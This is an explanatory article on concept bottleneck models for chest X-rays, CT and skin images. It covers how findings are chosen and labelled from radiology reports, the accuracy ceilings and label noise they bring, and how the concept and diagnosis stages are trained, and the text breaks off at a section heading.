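# Concept bottleneck models for medical images and radiology reports, and what they cost in accuracy

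## What a concept bottleneck model is, and why radiologists might want one

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that makes its prediction in two steps. It first scores an image on each of a short list of concepts, which in medicine are findings a clinician would recognise, such as "pleural effusion" (fluid between the lung and the chest wall) or "irregular margin". It then computes the diagnosis from those scores alone. Researchers have built CBMs for chest X-rays, CT scans of lung nodules and X-rays of arthritic knees, mostly in the hope that doctors could follow and correct a program that would otherwise give them only an answer.

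Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, already separate findings from diagnoses. A finding is something visible in the image. *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* gives the example of a patchy white appearance in the lungs, which pneumonia can cause, but so can many other conditions. In a radiology report, the Findings section describes what the radiologist observed, and the Impression section gives the conclusion, usually a diagnosis or a short list of candidates. A CBM works in the same order, predicting findings first and then using them to predict the diagnosis.

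### One X-ray, one probability, one heatmap

Suppose a patient has a cough and a fever. An ordinary image classifier processes the chest X-ray and returns "pneumonia, 81%". The classifier is a neural network, a very large formula whose constants are adjusted during training until its outputs match labelled examples. Its first and largest part, the image encoder, turns the pixels into an embedding, which is a list of perhaps 256 numbers, beginning 0.2, −1.3, 0.7. Similar images tend to have similar lists. A small final step turns the embedding into the 81%. Such a model is called a "black box" because none of the 256 numbers has a name, so the doctor cannot tell whether the result rests on a white patch in the lung or on something irrelevant at the edge of the film. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* that a doctor can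 neither justify nor contest such a recommendation, and may miss that the model was right for the wrong reason.

The usual remedy is a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the image. *Comparative evaluation of explainable vision models for bone tumour detection on radiographs* explains how the popular method Grad-CAM makes one. Grad-CAM starts with the network's feature maps, coarse grids that record where in the image each learned pattern occurs. It weights each grid by how strongly the diagnosis score responds to it, then adds the weighted grids and displays the sum as colours. For the patient with the cough, the lower right lung might appear red.

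A heatmap marks a location on the image but doesn't identify the finding there. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) includes a table in which a radiologist rated how strongly each finding is linked to each disease. Consolidation, where fluid or pus has replaced the air in part of the lung, has a strong link to pneumonia and to nothing else in the table. An opacity, meaning any area whiter than it should be, has only weak links, to pneumonia, suspected cancer and heart failure. The same red area on a heatmap could correspond to either finding. *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification* (Ali, Iftikhar and colleagues, 2026) describes the equivalent problem in CT, where heat along the edge of a nodule does not distinguish spiculation (spikes radiating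 outwards) from lobulation (rounded bulges).

Better heatmaps would not solve this problem. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that splits the X-ray into 64 patches, scores each one separately and averages the scores, so its heatmap shows exactly how much each patch contributed. The paper still lists as a limitation that the map cannot show which visual concept inside a patch produced its score.

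Heatmaps also often mark the wrong place. In the same study, the hottest point of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the region that radiologists had outlined in 38% of cases, averaged over ten kinds of finding, compared with 81% for a point chosen by a radiologist. Wienholt and colleagues warn against reading too much into such figures. Suppose a network detects fractures only by the "R" or "L" marker that shows the patient's side. A map that correctly showed this would miss every fracture, and so would score worse than a map that coloured bones at random. A more telling test is whether the map is faithful, meaning that it marks what the prediction depended on. Ali and colleagues tested this on 64 nodules by blurring the scan block by block, hottest blocks first, and tracking the prediction. Grad-CAM's order did no better than a random one, and it did worse than random when they reversed the procedure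 and restored blocks to a blurred scan.

Heatmap explanations have also fared poorly in clinical assessment, though the evidence is thin. In *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025), one radiologist rated explanations of 60 chest X-rays from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). Grad-CAM and two other heatmap methods mostly scored 0, often because they highlighted clear lung or areas outside the lungs.

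*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that after-the-fact explanations are useful despite their limitations. One use is catching shortcuts. When a network in the MedicalPatchNet study wrongly diagnosed a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), every heatmap method highlighted the chest tube, which doctors insert to treat that condition. A list of lung findings would not include the tube. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. Part of that gain may come from the second look. Tests on readers are rare. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* reviewed 14 studies and found none that measured the effect on readers or their workflow.

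### The same X-ray in four findings

A CBM for the same patient would put something like this in front of the doctor. The numbers are invented, as the patient is.

| Finding | Score (0 to 1) | Weight for pneumonia | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 0.9 | 2.4 | 2.16 |
| Opacity | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.06 |
| Fixed starting value | | | −1.65 |
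| Total | | | 1.45 |

A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−total)), turns the total of 1.45 into a probability of 0.81. This is the same answer the black box gave, but now the doctor can see that consolidation accounts for most of it. The enlarged heart has a negative weight because it points to a different explanation, heart failure.

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the design and introduced the notation f(g(x)) for its prediction, where x is the image, the concept predictor g maps the image to k concept scores, and the label predictor f maps those scores to the diagnosis. Their knee model grades arthritis severity from ten concepts (k = 10), such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Developers can train g and f separately, in sequence or together. In each case, the image influences the diagnosis only through g(x), so two knees with the same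 ten scores receive the same grade, even if their X-rays look very different.

That condition excludes some models that resemble CBMs. A network can predict findings and diagnosis in parallel from one embedding, but then changing a finding doesn't change the diagnosis. A network can also feed both the findings and the image into the final step, which gives the image a side channel, a route to the diagnosis that bypasses the named concepts.

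Advocates of the strict design say that people can read its reasoning, check it and correct it. In *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 papers, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) say that the scores explain the diagnosis only if f is itself simple enough to follow, as the weighted sum above is. The small neural network that Koh and colleagues used as f in their knee model is harder to read. A radiologist can check a score against the X-ray, for example by looking for consolidation. A developer can find out whether a wrong diagnosis came from a wrong score or from weighing correct scores wrongly.

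Researchers call this kind of correction an intervention. A person replaces a predicted score with their own value, and the model recomputes the diagnosis. If the radiologist judges that the supposed consolidation is only overlapping tissue and sets its score to 0, the total in the table falls to −0.71 and the probability of pneumonia to 33%. An intervention changes a number in the model and doesn't require the concept to cause the disease. For example, Koh and colleagues note that entering the true amount of swelling in a knee can improve the predicted arthritis grade even if swelling doesn't cause arthritis, because the two tend to occur together.

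Training a black box as usual and reading the findings out of its embedding afterwards might take less effort than training a CBM, but it was less accurate when Koh and colleagues tried it on the knee X-rays. The typical error of the recovered concept scores was 0.68, against about 0.53 for a CBM that had learned the concepts directly.

Learning concepts directly requires images with labelled findings, which are scarce. A vision-language model, trained on images and text together, can avoid this need. Models like CLIP have one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce embeddings, which are lists of numbers, in the same format. A program can then compare an X-ray with a phrase by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. It is 1 if the directions match and 0 if they are unrelated. If the X-ray's embedding were (3, 4) and that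 of "consolidation" were (4, 3), the similarity would be (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96. For a phrase at (4, −3), it would be 0. The similarity can serve as the X-ray's score for that concept.

Other vision-language models answer questions in sentences, and their answers can depend on how the question is worded. Rafferty and colleagues tested one of them, CXR-LLaVA, on healthy X-rays. It usually reported no finding when they asked whether any features indicated lung cancer, but it often described disease that was not there when they asked which features indicated lung cancer.

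### Forerunners

Diagnosis from listed findings is older than image recognition. Rafferty and colleagues trace their 2026 chest X-ray model back to INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference, programs of the 1980s that linked diseases to findings in a form people could inspect. Those programs could not learn to read images, so the findings had to come from elsewhere. According to Koh and colleagues, the idea appeared in computer vision around 2009, when Kumar and colleagues used it to recognise faces and Lampert and colleagues used it to identify animals. Both systems first predicted attributes that people had named, then predicted the identity from them. One attraction was that a system could identify a new species from a description of its attributes, without training pictures of it. End-to-end neural networks, which go directly from pixels to answer, soon became more accurate than these systems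 and left the impression that using named concepts reduces accuracy. A few specialised systems revived the approach in the late 2010s, including one for retinal disease. In 2020, Koh and colleagues showed that a developer can turn almost any end-to-end network into a CBM by resizing one layer to one unit per concept and training those units to match the concept labels. Knab and colleagues count two CBM papers from 2020 in their survey and fifty from 2025.

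### What the bottleneck may lose, and the measures of it

The old worry about accuracy is that a few concept scores can't capture everything relevant in an image. A chest X-ray holds millions of pixels, while the table above holds four scores. A cavity inside the white patch would make tuberculosis or an abscess more likely, but the table has no row for it. According to Knab and colleagues, the image must contain no further information about the diagnosis once the concept scores are known. If it does, that information is either lost or carried by scores whose names don't describe it, and the second case is called leakage. Adding concepts or using a more complicated f can recover accuracy but makes the model harder to understand.

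*Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) shows that the concepts in a bottleneck may add little diagnostic information. Its models combined eight radiologist-defined attributes of a lung nodule with the nodule's size, but distinguished malignant from benign nodules only about as well as size alone. Opinions differ on how general the problem is. Borra and colleagues call the trade-off between performance and transparency fundamental, but Koh and colleagues found little sign of it on knee X-rays.

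Measuring how much accuracy a given CBM loses requires a black-box baseline, a model with the same image encoder and training data but no concept layer. The loss is the baseline's performance minus the CBM's, on the same test set and measure. The choice of measure matters, and three recur in this literature.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose two patients with pneumonia score 0.9 and 0.6, and two without score 0.7 and 0.2. The patient with pneumonia scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

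Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers within each class, averaged over the classes. If 5 of 100 patients have a collapsed lung, a program that always answers "no" is 95% accurate, but its balanced accuracy is 50%. When Ali and colleagues predicted the pattern of calcium in lung nodules, some patterns were rare, so accuracy was 89.87% but balanced accuracy was 44.93%.

A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the condition occurs. If it gives 100 patients an 81% probability of pneumonia, about 81 of them should have it. The expected calibration error is computed by grouping predictions into bands and averaging the gap between predicted and observed frequency. In the 2026 study by Rafferty and colleagues, this error was 0.0079 for their CBM and 0.0377 for the direct image classifier. Calibration matters to a doctor deciding whether 81% is enough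 to start treatment, and a model that ranks patients well can still be badly calibrated.

### From scores to a written report

A language model can also turn concept scores into sentences for a report, since scores such as "consolidation 0.9, pleural effusion 0.2" are close to the content of a Findings section. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the language model writes using documents fetched for each case. For the patient with the cough, a search might fetch three earlier reports on patients with consolidation and no effusion, plus a guideline on follow-up X-rays, and add them to the model's instructions before it drafts the report.

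Some systems divide the writing among agents. An agent is a language model with a role, instructions and tools, and it can run searches or call other agents. One agent might draft the Findings section, and another might then compare each sentence with the concept scores and send the draft back if a sentence mentions an effusion that scored only 0.2.

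## Choosing the clinical concepts and getting labels for them

A CBM can only use the findings on its list, so a developer has to choose the list before training and then determine which of those findings appear in each of thousands of images. Published systems take their concepts from radiologists, standard reporting vocabularies, language models and archives of old reports.

### Lists drawn up by radiologists

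Choosing the concepts takes less work than getting labels for them. XpertXAI, the CBM that Rafferty and colleagues built for their 2025 study, sorts chest X-rays into six classes: healthy, lung cancer, pneumonia, pleural effusion, enlarged heart and pneumothorax. One consultant radiologist read sample reports for each class and marked the phrases that matter for the diagnosis. This took about 20 minutes and produced 17 concepts, such as "Nodule" for lung cancer and "Absent Lung Markings" for pneumothorax.

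Labelling images by hand costs far more. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes an earlier skin cancer system for which 14 dermatologists annotated 3,611 images. XpertXAI avoids this expense by using MIMIC-CXR, a public archive in which every chest X-ray comes with the report a radiologist wrote at the time. A program turns each report into concept labels in six steps:

1. It keeps the Findings and Impression sections and drops the rest, since a History section might mention last year's pneumonia.
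2. It removes punctuation and filler words, which leaves a list of short sentences.
3. It searches the sentences for the phrases on the radiologist's list.
4. It ignores negated mentions, such as "no pleural effusion".
5. It replaces each remaining phrase with a concept, using groups that the radiologist made by meaning.
6. It writes a 1 for every concept it found and a 0 for every other concept.

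Suppose the report on the patient with the cough reads "Patchy consolidation at the right base. No pleural effusion." The result is a binary vector, a list of 17 numbers with a 1 for "Consolidation" and 0 everywhere else. The concept predictor learns to reproduce this vector from the X-ray alone. Without step 4, it would learn from the same report that this X-ray shows an effusion.

The grouping in step 5 can greatly affect how often the model's concepts match the report. *Transparent and Clinically Interpretable AI for Lung Cancer Detection in Chest X-Rays* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2024) first treated each of 28 phrases as a separate concept, and the model's highest-scoring concept matched the report only 27.3% of the time. After a radiologist merged the phrases into six groups, it matched 97.1% of the time. Some of that increase is because six options are easier to match than 28, and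 because the longer list had counted "nodular opacity" and "nodular opacities" as different answers.

An expert list is limited to the concepts that one or two people thought of. Rafferty and colleagues name relying on a single radiologist as a limitation of their 2026 model, XpertCausal, but add that its concepts are standard findings that any radiologist would report.

### Standard reporting vocabularies

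Breast imaging already has a standard list of concepts in the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), which sets out the lesion properties radiologists should describe and the words they should use. *Post-Hoc Explainability of BI-RADS Descriptors in a Multi-task Framework* (2023) gives the BI-RADS categories for ultrasound. A lesion's shape can be oval, round or irregular, and its margin is either circumscribed (sharply outlined) or one of four suspicious kinds, including spiculated.

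*Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound* (2024) turns these terms into yes/no concepts that record whether each property suggests cancer. An oval lesion that lies parallel to the skin, with a circumscribed margin and no internal echoes, counts as benign on all four properties. This makes the model simple but loses distinctions, since blurred and spiculated margins get the same value.

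Because hospitals share the vocabulary, developers can pool their images. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis*, combined 20 datasets with 9,941 patients, though radiologists still had to annotate the descriptors afterwards. Their model uses the descriptors alongside the image, so it isn't a CBM, but their results give an idea of which descriptors are informative. They retrained the model six times, leaving out one group of descriptors each time. Removing the margin lowered the AUROC the most, from 0.824 to 0.781.

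Radiologists can disagree even when they use the same vocabulary. Zhong and colleagues note that radiologists differ substantially when they apply BI-RADS to ultrasound, where images are grainy and lesion edges are often unclear.

### Lists proposed by a language model

A language model can list concepts for any disease in seconds, and a vision-language model can then score the images without human labels. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) used GPT-3 in this way for everyday photographs. The paper warns that generated lists can miss important concepts for lack of specialist knowledge, and it describes human-labelled concepts as preferable for medical data where these exist. *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wang, Hou and Chen, 2024) also found that generated concepts make more sense for general images than for medical ones.

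Some of the generated concepts can't be seen in an image. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, examined lists that language models had written for photographs of skin lesions and found "warm to the touch" and "medical report" among the entries. A CBM will still score every photograph for warmth, based on whatever visual pattern happened to accompany the label in training. On one such list, the 10% of concepts that the model predicted worst had an average AUROC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. This may be partly because the object detector that supplied the labels was not made for medical images.

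De Santis and colleagues reversed the order by starting with a trained black-box model and separating its embedding into recurring visual patterns. They then showed GPT-4.1 example images with and without each pattern and asked it to name the pattern. GPT-4.1 also labelled up to about 1,000 images per concept, for $0.14 per concept. Naming and labelling all 73 skin concepts cost about $12. The worst tenth of these concepts reached an AUROC of 0.67. This method ensures that each pattern exists in the images, but the name can still be wrong. A few concepts for ordinary moles referred to skin tone, probably because the highlighted region included the skin around the mole.

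### Observations mined from report archives

The fourth approach is to have a program extract concepts from reports that radiologists have already written. This can produce very long lists. CLEAR, a chest X-ray system, uses 368,294 observations extracted this way. Such a list includes rare findings that someone writing a list in 20 minutes would miss, and it describes them in radiologists' own words. It also contains near-duplicates and remarks that can't be checked against a single image, such as "unchanged since March".

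Rafferty and colleagues compared their model, XpertXAI, with XCBs, a CBM that learns its concepts from reports without a radiologist's help. The two had similar recall (the share of the findings in the reports that the model named), at 0.88 for XpertXAI and 0.85 for XCBs. XpertXAI had higher precision (the share of named findings that were in the reports), at 0.77 compared with 0.59. The comparison somewhat favours XpertXAI, because they counted five concepts per X-ray for XCBs and two for XpertXAI, and naming more concepts leaves more room for false ones.

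Developers can clean up a mined list of concepts by matching it to standard terms. *MedConcept* (2026) takes its candidate names from public medical ontologies, which are structured dictionaries of medical terms. A separate language model then checks whether the patient's report supports each concept.

### Checking the list

Whatever the source, it is worth putting four questions to a list before paying for labels.

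- Is the concept visible? A radiologist who sees only the image, without the report or the patient's history, should be able to judge it.
- Do readers agree on it? Several radiologists should label the same few hundred images independently.
- Is it common enough to learn? The developer should count the positive examples in the training set, and count them again within each patient group.
- Do the concepts together suffice for the diagnosis? The developer can calculate the best accuracy that the list allows.

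The usual measure of agreement between readers is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement: κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If two readers agree on 80% of X-rays and would agree on 60% by chance, κ is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (Wei, Flanders and colleagues, 2026), 17 chest radiologists reviewed 1,000 X-rays, with three readers for each. Agreement (κ) was above 0.7 for most findings but only 0.48 for airspace opacity, the most frequent finding in the final dataset. Earlier studies had found similarly low agreement on opacity. The κ values probably overstate agreement, because each reader's labels were compared with a majority vote that included their own. A developer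 could drop a concept with such low agreement, define it more narrowly, or train on the share of readers who saw it instead of a yes-or-no label.

There is no fixed minimum number of examples per concept. Dermatologists labelled the skin photographs in SkinCon with 48 concepts, but only 22 have more than 50 positive examples each, and some researchers use only those 22. Accuracy can hide poor prediction of rare concepts. XpertCausal's concept predictor was 90% accurate on "Irregular Hilum/Mediastinum", a rare abnormality in the centre of the chest, but its AUROC for that concept was 0.73, among the lowest of the 11 concepts.

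### When the concepts do not suffice

Suppose the patient with the cough has pneumonia, and a second patient has tuberculosis. Both X-rays show consolidation and opacity, and neither shows an effusion or an enlarged heart. The second patient's X-ray also shows a cavity, but cavities aren't on the list of four findings, so both patients have the vector (1, 1, 0, 0). The label predictor must give them the same diagnosis, so it will be wrong about at least one of them however well it was trained.

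The same reasoning gives a ceiling for a whole dataset. For each distinct vector, the best possible label predictor chooses the most common diagnosis among the patients who share it. Here are 100 invented patients:

| Consolidation, opacity, effusion, enlarged heart | Pneumonia | Tuberculosis | Heart failure | Best possible correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

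The highest possible accuracy is 75%. The general formula is (1/N) × Σᵥ maxᵧ n(v, y), where N is the number of patients and n(v, y) is the number with vector v and diagnosis y. If 16 of the 20 patients with tuberculosis have a cavity, and so do 2 of the 50 with pneumonia, adding "cavity" to the list splits the first row in two. Choosing the most common diagnosis in each row is then right for 48 + 16 + 25 = 89 patients.

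*DermKG* (Huang, Li and Lin, 2026) does this calculation for SkinCon. SkinCon's 3,230 images have 813 distinct concept vectors, and 11.1% of the images share one description, "plaque" plus "erythema" (a raised patch and redness). The accuracy ceiling was 38.9% for naming which of 113 diseases an image shows. For nine broad categories it was 77.6%, though always answering "inflammatory" would be right 65.1% of the time. SkinCon's 48 concepts may be enough to sort skin conditions into broad groups, but they can't reliably identify the disease.

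Even these ceilings are optimistic, because the calculation chooses and scores the answers on the same images, so any image with a unique vector counts as correct. A long enough list of concepts would give every patient a unique vector and a ceiling of 100%, even if it contained no useful information. It therefore makes sense to also train a simple classifier on the true concept labels and test it on new patients. The best disease classifier that Huang and colleagues trained this way was right for 19.0% of new images.

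A CBM with an incomplete list can still exceed its calculated accuracy ceiling, because the calculation assumes yes/no concepts, while a real model passes on graded scores such as 0.9 or 0.7. Part of the extra information may be legitimate, such as a higher score for denser consolidation, and the rest is leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) trained CBMs with some of the necessary concepts missing. When training put little weight on matching the concept labels, these models were about as accurate as those with the full list. Their accuracy fell only when training enforced the concepts strictly.

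A similar gap exists on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species often used to test CBMs. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the features that annotators had recorded for each photograph. The best one identified the species 37.5% of the time, whereas widely used CBMs have reported accuracies above 70%. The annotations contain errors, so 37.5% isn't a strict upper limit, but a gap this large suggests that the models use something besides the named features.

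### Noisy labels

Labels that a program extracts from reports contain mistakes. Wei and colleagues had one language model extract the findings from each report and another sort them into 12 categories. Radiologists then looked at the X-rays without seeing the reports. For 61.9% of the 1,000 X-rays, most of the radiologists did not fully agree with the labels. Agreement would probably be higher for ordinary X-rays, since the sample was chosen to include difficult cases and 40% had three or more findings. Some of the disagreement was with the original radiologist rather than the language models.

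Labels are least accurate for rare concepts. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), on a severe form of lung failure, compared a language model's labels with those of experts. For pancreatitis, which 2.7% of the patients had, recall was 0.96 but precision was 0.24. At these rates, among 1,000 patients, the language model would find 26 of the 27 cases and wrongly label about 82 other patients as having pancreatitis.

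A different error occurs when a report leaves out a finding. A radiologist describing a large tumour may not mention a small effusion, and the procedure in XpertXAI would record "no effusion". *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (2026) reports the same weakness in concepts taken from captions of skin images. De Santis and colleagues allow a third value, "not annotated", which the training procedure skips. Phrase lists can also produce wrong labels. In the 2024 study by Rafferty and colleagues, "normal" was one of the phrases for a healthy scan, so a report of a lung mass that also mentioned a normal heart could be labelled as both a healthy scan and a mass.

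Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped concept labels at random before training to measure the effect of such errors. On CUB, flipping 10% of the labels reduced accuracy by 16.6 percentage points, and flipping 30% reduced it by 51. On a dataset of animals, flipping 30% reduced accuracy by only 9.4 points, so the harm depends heavily on the task. Wrong concept labels did much more damage than wrong species labels. The loss was concentrated in about 23% of the concepts, so average concept accuracy is a poor warning sign. Correcting the scores by hand after training helped but didn't fully repair the models. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes a training objective that reduces the damage from random flips.

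Labeling mistakes in real datasets are rarely random. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared SkinCon's labels for light and dark skin within the same disease. The odds that annotators had marked erythema (redness) were 0.17 times as high on dark skin as on light skin. For example, if they marked it in half of the photographs of light skin, they would mark it in about 15% of those of dark skin. Missed cases are the most likely explanation, because redness is harder to see on dark skin, but Li and colleagues could not confirm this. A model trained on the labels reproduced the pattern on new images, with an odds ratio of 0.25.

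Software for finding label errors did not help Li and colleagues detect erythema that image captions mentioned but SkinCon's labels omitted. The three detectors they tried had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65, while a rule that used only the name of the disease reached 0.72. Such detectors mostly look for labels that differ from a trained model's predictions, but this model had learned to reproduce the omissions. A more dependable check is to have several radiologists label a random sample without seeing the existing labels, then calculate precision and recall for each concept and patient group. This check will still miss findings that are not visible in the image.

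### Circular labels

Concept labels are circular when they come from the same statement as the diagnosis. For example, a report might read "Right basal infection, consistent with pneumonia." XpertXAI's list includes "Infection" as a concept for pneumonia, so this sentence can supply both the concept label and the diagnosis. The label predictor then learns to predict pneumonia from infection, and the doctor gets the explanation "pneumonia, because of infection", which doesn't describe anything in the image.

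Published systems carry this risk. Rafferty and colleagues state in their 2026 paper that the concept labels and the diagnoses come from the same reports, through the same kind of phrase matching. Their 2024 study counted "lung cancer" and "carcinoma" as phrases for the concept "Mass". A high "Mass" score from that model may mean that the X-ray resembles those on which a radiologist had already diagnosed cancer.

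Labelling by class has the same effect. De Santis and colleagues examined a method that labels each concept only on images of the classes it should describe. When they replaced the concept names with random words, the model still came close to the black box's accuracy on CUB, using only one or two "concepts" per prediction. A concept labelled positive for only one species works as a label for that species, whatever the concept is called. When they labelled every concept on all the images, accuracy dropped substantially.

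CUB's usual concept labels have a related fault because they come from a majority vote within each species. Every photograph of a species therefore has the same labels, even for parts of the bird that aren't visible. Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels match what annotators saw in the individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A model that recognises the species can infer the labels from it and score 100%, so the 96.5% concept accuracy that Park and colleagues measured before adding noise doesn't by itself show that their model detected the concepts in each photograph.

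A developer can look for circular labels by reading the phrase list for synonyms of the diagnosis, checking whether a single concept almost determines each diagnosis, and repeating the random-word test. The best remedy is to take the diagnosis from a separate source, such as a biopsy or a later CT scan. Where that isn't possible, the developer can at least remove concepts that express a judgment about the diagnosis. *Deep BI-RADS Network for Improved Cancer Detection from Mammograms* (2024) uses the BI-RADS descriptions of a lesion but leaves out the overall BI-RADS score, because it expresses the radiologist's suspicion of cancer. The highest score before a biopsy, category 5, means a likelihood of cancer above 95%. A CBM that included the overall score as a concept would lose almost no accuracy compared with a black box, because the radiologist would already have made the diagnosis.

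## Training the model from image to findings to diagnosis

A developer can train the concept predictor and the label predictor once the training images have concept labels and diagnoses. The training method affects what the concept scores mean, which is easier to see after following a finished model through one prediction.

### From three scores to an explanation

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a CBM has three concepts: consolidation, pleural effusion and air bronchogram. An air bronchogram is a dark branching line that appears where an air-filled airway runs through airless lung, and it often accompanies pneumonia. For the patient with the cough, the concept predictor scores the three concepts 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7. The label predictor is a linear layer, which adds a weighted sum of these scores to a fixed value called the bias.

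| Finding | Score | Weight | Contribution | Average score in training set | Contribution relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.3 | −0.05 |
| Air bronchogram | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Bias | | | −1.50 | | 0.00 |
| Total (logit) | | | 1.45 | | 1.45 |

The total, or logit, is 1.45, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 81%. A program can sort the contributions by size and show the doctor: "Pneumonia, 81%. Main reasons: consolidation (+1.80) and air bronchogram (+1.05). Pleural effusion made little difference (+0.10)." It can also show how a different score would change the result. With a consolidation score of 0, for example, the logit would be −0.35 and the probability 41%.

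The last two columns compare the patient with a blank X-ray and with an average one, a choice that developers easily overlook. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* uses the average. It rescales every concept so that its mean over the training set is 0, then draws the largest contributions as a bar chart, with "NOT" in front of any concept that scores below average. Measured this way, air bronchogram becomes the main reason for the diagnosis, because high consolidation scores are common in this training set and high air bronchogram scores are rare. Both columns add up to 1.45, so the total doesn't show which comparison was used, and an explanation should state it.

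Both explanations show exactly how the scores produce the diagnosis, but not why consolidation scored 0.9, because the concept predictor is still a neural network that nobody can interpret.

### Three ways to train the two halves

Training adjusts a network to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get further from the labels. For a yes/no concept with score p, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is −ln(p) if the concept is present and −ln(1 − p) if it is absent. If the patient's report records the consolidation and the air bronchogram but no effusion, the concept losses are 0.11, 0.22 and 0.36. If the patient has pneumonia and the predicted probability is 0.81, the diagnosis loss is 0.21.

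Koh and colleagues write L_C for the concept loss and L_Y for the diagnosis loss. With c for the true concept labels and y for the true diagnosis, they compare three ways to train g, the concept predictor, and f, the label predictor:

- In independent training, g minimises the sum of L_C(g(x), c) over the training images, and f minimises the sum of L_Y(f(c), y). The label predictor learns from the true labels and meets predicted scores only when the model is in use.
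- In sequential training, g learns in the same way. Then f minimises the sum of L_Y(f(g(x)), y), so it learns from the scores that g produces.
- In joint training, g and f together minimise the sum of L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c). The constant λ sets how much the concept labels count.

Independent and sequential training produce the same concept predictor, g. The diagnosis has no influence on it, so its scores stay as close to the concept labels as the network can get them. The two methods differ in the weights of f. An independently trained f learns from vectors such as (1, 0, 1), for which the table's weights give 88%, but in use it receives scores such as (0.9, 0.2, 0.7). A sequentially trained f learns from such scores and can adapt to them. If g often misses air bronchograms, f may give them less weight, so a low weight can mean that g detects a finding unreliably rather than that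 the finding is unimportant.

Joint training lets the diagnosis loss change the concept scores. A second patient, for example, has pneumonia and consolidation but no air bronchogram, with scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The model gives pneumonia a probability of 63%. Raising the air bronchogram score to 0.5 would increase that to 76% and reduce the diagnosis loss by 0.18, but it would also increase the concept loss by 0.59. With λ = 1, the change would raise the total loss, but with λ = 0.01 the concept penalty is only 0.006, so training will favour the false score. The score would still be labelled "air bronchogram", but it would partly measure how much the X-ray resembles pneumonia in general.

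As λ approaches 0, the model becomes a black box, and as λ grows very large, the result approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the best final predictions while keeping the concepts accurate, which was 1 for knees and 0.01 for birds. With joint training at λ = 1, the typical error on the knee concepts was 0.54, compared with 0.53 for the other two methods. A λ that works on one dataset can make the concepts less accurate on another. At λ = 0.01, the value chosen for birds, the knee model's concept scores matched the true findings less well, and replacing them with the true values made the arthritis grades slightly less accurate.

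Developers also have to decide whether f receives probabilities or logits. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.99 are close, but their logits are 2.2 and 4.6. Koh and colleagues used logits for the sequential and joint bird models. When they tried probabilities in the joint model, it misidentified more birds, perhaps because probabilities make training harder. But logits are awkward for doctors to enter, because certainty that a finding is present corresponds to an infinite logit.

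Independent or sequential training is the safer starting point for a model whose scores doctors will read. It also doesn't need unusual equipment. Rafferty and colleagues used one graphics card with 6 GB of memory to train the concept predictor for their 2026 study, which split 40,083 pairs of X-rays and reports into training, validation and test sets.

### When only some images have concept labels

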